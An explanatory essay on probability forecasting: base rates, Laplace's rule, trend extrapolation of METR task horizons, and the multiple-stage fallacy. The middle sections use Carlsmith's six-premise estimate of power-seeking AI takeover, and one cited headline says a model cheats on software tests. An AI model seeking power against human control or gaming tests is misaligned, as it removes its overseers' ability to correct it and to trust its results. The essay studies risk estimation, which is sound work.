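A case usually fits more than one reference class. For a novel, Kahneman and Tversky consider books by the same author, books on the same topic and all hardback novels. A broad class has plenty of cases, but many are poor comparisons. Narrowing the class improves the comparisons but may leave too few to show the full range of outcomes.

Node B, the agreement between the US and China, has the same problem. The two governments have about five years to sign, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031, so the natural measure is the share of past five-year periods in which governments signed a similar agreement.

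The closest precedent for rival powers accepting inspection is probably nuclear arms control. Washington and Moscow signed four treaties that limited their nuclear arsenals and provided for on-site inspection: the INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991), START II (1993) and New START (2010). Another possible reference class is treaties that both the US and China signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) both provide for inspection, but they are multilateral. The US and China have never signed a bilateral treaty that provides for inspection.

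| Reference class | Years counted | Five-year periods with a signature | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Moscow, nuclear arsenals, on-site inspection | 1950–2024 | 3 of 15 | 0.20 |
| The same treaties, counted from a later date | 1985–2024 | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| Weapons treaties with inspection signed by both the US and China | 1980–2024 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 |
| The same, between the US and China alone | 1980–2024 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

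All four rows are defensible. Spending breaks even when the probability at node B is about 0.067, so the funder would spend the money if it used any of the first three rows and keep it if it used the last. The first two rows contain the same treaties and differ only in when the count begins. An analyst who wanted a high number could start in 1985 and reasonably justify it by saying that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power that year. It is therefore better to write down the reference class and its dates before counting.

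Neither the US nor China has ratified the test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force, so nobody can demand an inspection under it. As node B is worded, a similar agreement on AI would still count as a yes. It might create little demand for the funder's tools, but node C covers that.

### Laplace's rule for events that have never happened

A rate of 0 in nine periods doesn't mean that an event is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. His method assumes that the event has the same chance, p, of happening in each period, and that before any evidence arrives, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

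For a given p, the chance of n empty years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, that comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m empty years is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years are empty, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one event in the next m years is whatever remains:

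m / (n + m + 1)

For node B, m is 5 and n is the number of years in which the US and China could have signed an agreement limiting AI but did not. If the count starts in 2023, when both countries attended the first international summit on AI safety, n is 3 and the probability is 5/9, or 0.56. If it starts in about 2011, shortly before the current neural network boom, n is 15 and the probability is 0.24. If it starts in 1956, when a Dartmouth College workshop gave the field its name, n is 70 and the probability is 0.07. These estimates differ only because the count starts in different years.

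The problem is the assumption that all values of p are equally likely. It gives every event a probability of 0.5 in its first year, even one as implausible as a treaty to ban chess. The assumption hardly matters when the record is long, but it largely determines the estimate when the record covers only three years.

The rule can also produce incoherent probabilities. Suppose the funder asks separately whether the first agreement will be signed in Geneva, in Beijing or somewhere else. None of these has happened in three years, so the rule gives each a probability of 0.56. Only one can happen, yet the probabilities add up to 1.67, and an opponent could make a Dutch book against anyone who bet at those prices.

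### Fixing the first-year chance

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) keeps Laplace's method of learning from years without success but replaces the starting assumption. The report, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates when developers will build artificial general intelligence. As Epoch AI explains in an illustrated guide, the model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The analyst chooses an estimate of that chance for the first year, and the model lowers the estimate after each year without success.

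If the first-year chance is 1/k, the probability of at least one event in the next m years after n empty ones is:

m / (k − 1 + n + m)

Setting k to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 50 has the same effect as adding 48 imaginary empty years to the record before applying Laplace's rule, and setting it to 300 adds 298. For node B, with m = 5, the results are:

| First-year chance | 3 empty years | 15 empty years | 70 empty years |
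|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 1/50 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1/300 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The start date now matters little, particularly in the last row, but the first-year chance matters a lot. With three empty years, a funder who picks 1/50 spends the money and a funder who picks 1/300 keeps it. To defend either choice, the funder has to look at how quickly governments agreed on limits for other dangerous technologies, which means choosing a reference class again. This still improves on Laplace's rule, because the assumption is visible and people can argue about it.

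Critics also object to the idea of a trial. A treaty usually follows years of talks, so the chance of signing is much higher in the year after negotiators finish a draft than in the year before they meet. There may also be no meaningful "first trial". Davidson partly avoids the problem for AI by also defining a trial as a given increase in research effort or computing power, so that years with larger increases count for more. The equivalent at node B might be a round of negotiations, but there have been too few rounds to base an estimate on.

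The method works worst when it leaves out good evidence. Node A concerns an AI system doing months of research. Counting years without success from 1956 gives a probability of 0.025 for the three years to the end of 2029 if the first-year chance is 1/50, and 0.008 if it is 1/300. Both calculations treat 2026 as just another year without success. Davidson calls his priors semi-informative because they use only a little of the evidence, and he expects forecasters to add the rest, which for node A includes several years of measurements.

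### Extrapolating the trend at node A

The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons. METR fits a curve that relates an AI agent's chance of success at a task to the time skilled people needed for it (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

On METR's tasks, this length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. An exponential trend needs only three numbers to project:

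date reached = starting date + doubling time × log2(target ÷ starting horizon)

A three-month project takes about 500 hours of work, and a six-month project takes about 1,000. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 500 takes about five doublings.

The doubling time depends on which years the analyst includes. METR (2026) put it at 89 days for models released since 2024, or 109 days on its older set of tasks. Over the whole series since 2019, it was about 196 days. This choice is similar to choosing a start date for Laplace's rule, but it matters less here because the trend from either period reaches 500 hours before the deadline at node A.

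METR has since extended its measurements to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Because these figures are second-hand, the table below shows them next to the older ones. It counts a working week as 40 hours and dates that result to Astra's release in September 2026.

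| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 500 hours | Reaches 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 89 days | July 2027 | October 2027 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 196 days | January 2029 | July 2029 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 196 days | August 2028 | March 2029 |

The starting horizons are uncertain. METR warns about measurements above 16 hours because it has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 in the older set were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that nobody completed. A systematic error in the human times as large as the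 typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date by only about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. An error in the doubling time shifts the date further with every doubling. ErnestScribbler suggests that the doubling time could be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but this is untested.

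A forecast from January 2026 shows how relying on the older trend can go wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of that year. In January, the best model's horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. If Faisal's figure is right, the outcome is near the top of her range. Her procedure was sensible, but she gave the recent acceleration too little weight.

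The estimate that changed her mind was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The November figures make it more likely that the acceleration is real.

### What the benchmark leaves out

All the dates in the table fall before the end of 2029. Taken literally, they would justify a probability of 0.9 or more at node A. The funder's 0.5 is much lower because an AI system with a 500-hour horizon on METR's tasks may still be unable to carry out a three-month research project.

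Reliability accounts for part of the difference. A 50% horizon allows failure on half the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, so requiring 80% reliability would add at least two doublings. The written rule for node A requires success on only five projects out of ten, so the 50% horizon is the right one to use. A funder who needed a dependable researcher would have to start from the 80% horizon.

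A larger problem is that METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced colleague might need far less time.

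METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is representative of the work in a research project, so the test-design result bears directly on node A.

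Records of real work provide another check. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks on their own inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the rate ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

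METR's method can turn these percentages into horizons. If we represent each range by its geometric midpoint and draw a logistic curve through the two points for each month, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled 1.4 times in seven months, or once every five months. Reaching 500 hours would take almost eight more doublings, which at that pace would happen by about January 2030.

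Each curve has only two points, and the projection covers a more than 200-fold increase. Still, the result suggests that the main disagreement is about the starting point. The pace on real work is only moderately slower than on METR's tasks, but the horizon in October was about one eighteenth of a working week.

Naam draws a gloomier conclusion from the same kind of data. He finds that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of tasks lasting about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is 9 minutes. The horizons that analysts derive from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. The curves above give similar 80% horizons, about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. His argument is strongest for uses that can't tolerate failure,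 and weaker at node A, where half of the projects may fail.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. METR examined this from inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the gain to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Naam notes that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

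Some forecasters have changed their estimates a lot in response. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". That event is more demanding than node A and has a deadline two years earlier.

### The record of technology forecasts

How much to trust these projections depends on how similar ones have turned out. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half to have arrived on time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and found them highly accurate overall. Forecasts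 about gathering and processing information did markedly better than those about technologies with physical effects.

So Node A belongs to the more predictable group, but the comparison is loose. Most of the old forecasts lacked probabilities and precise criteria, so the assessors had to decide what counted as a success. Forecasts described as "very likely" should also have come true more than half the time.

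Energy costs allow a stricter test because forecasts can be checked against published figures. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of forecasting what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. One used the ranges experts had given in earlier surveys, and the other extrapolated past costs, either over time or against the total amount produced. Overall, the extrapolations had central values closer to the real costs, and their ranges contained the real costs more often. Both methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Most participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament likewise underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

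This favours starting node A from a measured trend rather than an expert's impression, and giving it a wider range than feels natural. It doesn't show that a benchmark trend will carry over to research. Solar panel buyers care directly about cost per watt, but the funder at node A cares about research, and METR's tasks are only a proxy for that.

### From the trend to 0.5

The funder can now combine the two readings of the evidence. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to the view that progress on METR's tasks carries over to research almost in full. In that case, every date in the table falls before the deadline, and 0.85 leaves some room for a slowdown. It gives the other 0.7 to the view that OpenAI's records are the better guide. They point to a date just after the deadline, with a wide margin on both sides, so 0.45 seems reasonable. Together these give:

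0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.57

The event also requires somebody to run the test in time and the judges to reach a verdict. If the funder gives that a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.51, which the funder rounds to 0.5.

The 0.3 is a judgement that reasonable people will disagree about. If the funder changed it to 0, node A would be about 0.41, and if it changed it to 1, about 0.77. Both are above one third, the level at which the grant breaks even. Research may also depend on a kind of judgement that doesn't improve along either trend. If the funder gives that view a probability of 0.2, and assumes the event can't happen if it is right, node A falls from 0.51 to 0.41, which is still enough to justify spending.

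### When to leave the base rate

Node B has no trend to project, so the funder begins with a reference class. The 15 five-year periods of nuclear diplomacy are the most useful, because they include both successes and failures between two rival powers. They give a base rate of 0.20, and the funder has to decide whether its reasons for expecting a lower probability are good enough.

A reason to adjust the base rate counts only if it distinguishes this case from the others in the class. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing is not such a reason, because Washington and Moscow were also rivals and the 0.20 already reflects that. The lack of any earlier treaty of this kind between Washington and Beijing might be one, since only some of the 15 periods began with such a treaty in place.

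The size of the adjustment depends on how much more common the fact is when the event happens than when it does not:

new odds = base-rate odds × (share of successes with the fact ÷ share of failures with the fact)

Washington and Moscow signed a treaty in three of the 15 periods, and only one of those three began without a precedent. Of the 12 periods with no signature, seven began without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/3 divided by 7/12, or 0.57. The base rate of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.25, and multiplying these by the ratio gives odds of 0.143, or a probability of 0.125. A direct count confirms this, since they signed a treaty in one of the eight periods that began without a precedent. Although the figure comes from counted cases, one treaty more or less would change it a lot.

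For the last step, from 0.125 to 0.10, there are no past cases to count. An agreement with inspection is harder to negotiate for AI than for missiles, because inspectors can find silos while AI developers can copy software unseen. But node B is conditional on an AI system having already done months of research by itself, which could alarm both governments into making concessions. The funder thinks the first consideration is slightly stronger and multiplies the odds by 0.78.

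Adjustments that rest on argument alone should probably stay small, because it is easy to think of one more reason for the conclusion one already favours. A factor of two in the odds, in either direction, is a sensible limit. Applied to 0.125, it gives a range of 0.067 to 0.22. The lower end is the break-even probability for node B, so a funder who declined to fund because an agreement seemed too unlikely would need evidence from beyond the nuclear cases that counts against an agreement by more than two to one.

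## Splitting an event into stages and multiplying

The funder multiplies the 0.5 at node A by the 0.10 at node B and the 0.6 at node C to get a joint probability of 0.03. Critics of this method say that people who estimate an event stage by stage usually arrive at a probability that is far too low. Much of the argument over this has been about one estimate of the risk from advanced AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

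In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, destroying humanity's long-term potential. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Here, a misaligned APS system is one that would seek power in ways nobody intended.

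| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
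| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems, none of which plans strategically, might do most of the work. He finds premise 3 the hardest to assess. He expects developers to struggle to control a system's aims, but he also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment.

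At premise 4, he is pessimistic about international cooperation but thinks smaller accidents will probably have warned people by then. He puts premise 5 at only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the end of human control. He says he has not thought much about premise 6.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the 5% for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not change the six figures. He is not confident in any of them. Low-end and high-end figures for the premises give totals of about 0.1% and 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He also concedes that the premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market. "Much harder" and "attractive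 to deploy" would both fail the clarity test.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the estimate, and Carlsmith collected their answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, who gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows the superforecasters' medians beside Carlsmith's figures and those of four reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who forecast AI progress; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; and the philosopher David Thorstad.

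| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 77% | 65% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 75% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
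| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave the highest total, above 77%. The remaining reviewers' totals ranged from under 0.001% to 12%. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

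The separate stages show what people disagree about, even though a range from 0.00002% to 77% is useless as a forecast. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a 42% chance of all coming true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If those three held, they gave the last three a 0.5% chance, against his 25%. They were less worried because they expected people to contain the damage, which a comparison of the overall estimates, 1% and 5%, would not have shown. Carlsmith also thinks the gap at premise 6 is partly a disagreement about ethics, which no forecasting record can settle.

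The wording may have affected the answers too. The same superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 40%, half of what they gave to APS systems, and Carlsmith doubts that the definitions differ enough to explain so large a gap. All of these answers predate most of the progress that the funder considered at node A, so the figures for premise 1 in particular are out of date.

In two columns of the table, the overall estimate is well above the product. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, though multiplying a group's medians can itself distort the result. Critics of the method would predict gaps in this direction.

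### Forgetting that the earlier stages happened

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspects that it made even his own estimate of 77% too low. The name covers three mistakes that need different remedies: forgetting to assume that the earlier stages have happened, avoiding probabilities close to 1, and treating an optional stage as a required one. Carlsmith discusses all three in his report.

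The first mistake can cause a large error, as the trick coin from earlier shows. The coin has either two heads or two tails, and the chance of heads on any single toss is 0.5. Someone who multiplies six of these 0.5s together gets a 1.6% chance of six heads in a row. The right answer is 50%, because after one head the other five are certain.

The same mistake can reverse the funder's decision. Suppose that the probability of an agreement is 0.10 if A happens and 0.02 if it does not. An adviser who is asked simply "How likely is a US–China agreement with inspection by the end of 2031?" should average the two cases:

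0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06

That is a good answer to the question, but it does not belong at node B. If the funder puts it there, the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.018, just below the break-even figure of 0.02. The grant's expected value falls from 0.5 units to −0.1, and the funder wrongly keeps its money, even though neither it nor the adviser has misjudged anything about the world.

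This mistake is harder to avoid when the stages depend on a person's general outlook. Imagine an adviser who is evenly split between two views of AI. On one view, each of six stages has a 0.4 chance, and on the other each has a 0.9 chance. The adviser's average for any single stage is 0.65, and 0.65 to the sixth power is 0.075. The correct calculation takes each view separately:

0.5 × 0.4^6 + 0.5 × 0.9^6 = 0.27

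The total is more than three times as high because each stage that happens is evidence for the second view. After five stages have happened, the adviser should be 98% sure of that view and put the sixth at about 0.89 rather than 0.65. Few people make an adjustment that large in their heads. It requires them to imagine having been wrong about how the world works, as well as about a particular event.

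The reviewers' answers are weak evidence that outlooks of this kind influenced their estimates. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others, and the correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. With only about a dozen reviewers, that could be chance.

The remedy is to describe the world at each node before giving a number. At node B, the adviser would picture the start of 2030. An outside panel has just confirmed that an AI system completed five research projects that would take skilled people months, and officials in Washington and Beijing are reading the panel's report. Conditioning properly can also lower a number. An AI system that does months of research might help somebody else build inspection tools before the funder does, and the 0.6 at node C has to allow for that.

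### Avoiding numbers close to 1

A small underestimate at each stage becomes a large one in the product. If six stages each have a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.26. Someone who cautiously estimates 0.7 for each stage gets 0.12, which is less than half the correct product, even though each estimate is only an eighth too low.

Multiplying enough stages together gives a low total even when the estimate for each stage is high. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 and is divided into 24 steps with equal conditional probabilities. Each of those probabilities must then be about 0.996. People rarely give estimates that high, and someone who assigns 0.95 to every step gets a total of 0.29. An advocate can therefore make an event look unlikely by adding more steps.

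The best-known forecast to go wrong in this way was Nate Silver's. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, according to Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. Silver expected Trump's campaign to face "six stages of doom", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Giving Trump an even chance at each stage produces 1.6%, which is close to Silver's figure. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't just get unlucky" but had made a big mistake.

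The method looks poor, although one surprising result cannot prove that 2% was wrong. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that the forecaster underrated him, so his chance at the fourth should be well above one half. Silver may therefore have arrived at 2% as much by failing to raise the later probabilities to reflect survival of the earlier stages as by favoring middling numbers.

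Reluctance to give probabilities near 1 does not fully explain Carlsmith's 5%. In a shorter version of his argument with three premises, he gives 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%. The gap between 20% and 95% is too large to come from that reluctance. In his replies, Carlsmith says that he finds the hopeful possibilities more likely than Soares does, on points ranging from the difficulty of alignment to the competence of governments. Thorstad's column shows that some people will also use extreme numbers near 0. His total is tiny almost entirely because two of his probabilities are 0.1% and 0.5%.

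Stage probabilities near 0 need more scrutiny than those near 1, because adjusting them can change the product far more. Raising a stage's probability from 0.9 to 1 increases the product by only a ninth, while lowering one from 0.1 to 0.001 divides the product by 100.

### Treating an optional stage as required

The product of Carlsmith's figures is the probability that all six premises are true, and a catastrophe could happen without that. Carlsmith gives some examples. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident although it looked unattractive. Systems that fall short of his definition of APS might seek power too. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk he is interested in:

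P(outcome) = P(outcome and all the stages) + P(outcome by any other route)

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the size of the last term. Carlsmith treats it as small, adding a percentage point or two to his estimate, and he says he would worry far less about the next half-century if he learned that one of the premises was false. Soares agrees that other routes exist, and counts them as another reason to think his own 77% estimate is too low.

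For each stage, a forecaster can ask whether the final outcome could still happen if that stage failed. The funder's tree passes this test at node A only because the funder is assumed to gain nothing from an agreement without an AI milestone. If the tools would be just as valuable without the milestone, the tree would be missing a path with probability 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.006. Adding it would raise the probability of a payoff from 0.03 to 0.036.

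### The opposite error: adding up routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model like Carlsmith's conjunctive because the disaster requires every condition to hold. The disaster can therefore be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, for which the page gives a later essay by Soares as its example, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Both models are simplifications, since a real disaster might need two conditions together, or a third alone.

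People who argue disjunctively can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk. If someone lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe, finds none of them absurd, and gives each 5%, adding them produces 50%. The chance of at least one is only about 40% if they are independent. A more serious problem is that people may give 5% to anything that doesn't seem absurd. If the right probability for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. This error is harder to catch because people who call a risk "disjunctive" often don't write down the probabilities they are implicitly adding.

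Soares and Lifland both object to the direction of Carlsmith's argument as well as its length. They think it more natural to list what has to go right for humanity to survive, which makes survival the conjunctive outcome and gives every cautious number the opposite effect. Carlsmith tried this in an appendix. In the three-premise version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if nobody can build APS systems (35%), or if they can but alignment is not especially hard (65%), or if it is hard but the systems still do not take power (80%):

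0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.95

This matches his 5%, but he chose the figures to be consistent, so the match is not a test. He says he had grown too used to the six premises for the exercise to remove much bias. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups and see whether their answers add up to 100%.

His main reply to the critics is that using fewer premises can also mislead people. If an event requires five things to go a certain way, a forecaster who estimates its probability in one step can more easily forget some of them. A bias in multiplying stages does not show that estimating in one step is better.

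An experiment supports him on this point. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe questioning two groups of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the average estimates were 0.47% for the invasion followed by suspension and 0.14% for the suspension. A convincing story made the two events together seem more likely than one of them. Writing down a probability for the invasion, and another for the suspension given the invasion, would have exposed the error.

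### How the list of branches changes the answers

A forecaster can split an event into alternative causes or results as well as into successive stages. Psychologists have studied splitting into alternatives for longer, and have found that the probabilities people assign depend on which alternatives are listed.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each would cause. The full diagram had six branches for specific types of problem and one for "all other problems", to which people assigned 7.8% of failures. Other participants saw a diagram without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. When the diagram instead left out the battery, fuel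 system and other engine problems, the share should have been 61.1%, but people gave it 22.7%.

Later researchers called this the pruning bias. Professional mechanics showed it too, and telling people to think about what the diagram omitted only partly reduced it. This matters for optional stages, because people who use a tree will underrate the routes it leaves out. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for "all other problems" may be too small for the same reason.

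Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out what an event includes usually brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together seem more likely than the whole. In one study, people put the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. In the same way, a longer list of routes to catastrophe can make catastrophe seem more likely, even if the original description already covered every route.

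The larger total can be the more accurate one. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the people who judged the parts came closer to the truth. The experiment shows that splitting an event changes the estimate, but it doesn't show which estimate to believe.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a further effect, which they call partition dependence. They argue that people start by dividing the probability equally among whatever branches they see, and then adjust too little for what they know. Over five studies, the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were not immune. A simple way to write it, with n branches, is:

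stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × actual belief

Suppose an adviser believes that the agreement at node B has a probability of 0.10, and w, the weight on the equal split, is 0.2. With two branches, "agreement with inspection" and "anything else", the adviser reports 0.18. If the funder divides "anything else" into four branches, the adviser reports 0.12. The joint probability falls from 0.054 to 0.036, although the adviser's belief is the same.

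The funder's 0.10 is less exposed to this because it started from a count of treaties. To test a number based on impressions, the funder can show half of its advisers one list of branches and the other half a different list. If the answers differ a lot, the number depends partly on the list.

### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Splitting an event into stages is worthwhile if it makes the estimate more accurate. The most direct tests of this have used quantities that the researchers could look up. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems where the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. They then ran their own experiments, with ten problems and 280 people. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made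 the other estimates worse.

Tests with probability distributions are less encouraging. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found that decomposition improved neither the accuracy nor the calibration of people's estimates of uncertain quantities, though *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables* (Hora, Dodd and Hora, 1993) found that it improved calibration. None of these experiments concerned a chain of conditional events decades away, so they cannot show whether multiplying the probabilities of six premises about AI is better than making one overall guess.

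Splitting should help more when the errors in the stage estimates partly cancel. Suppose each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are random and independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the typical error in the product, measured on a log scale, will grow with the square root of the number of stages. If the errors all point the same way, none of them cancel, and the log error grows in proportion to the number of stages.

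| Number of stages | Typical error if independent | Error if all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 | 1.9 times | 4.8 times |

A direct guess at the probability of an unfamiliar event could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Splitting the event into six stages would give a smaller error if the errors in the stages were independent, but a larger one if every estimate were too low out of caution. With three stages, the error would be smaller in both cases. This seems a good reason to prefer short chains, especially when one person supplies all the numbers and the same outlook affects each of them.

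### When to split, and how to check the result

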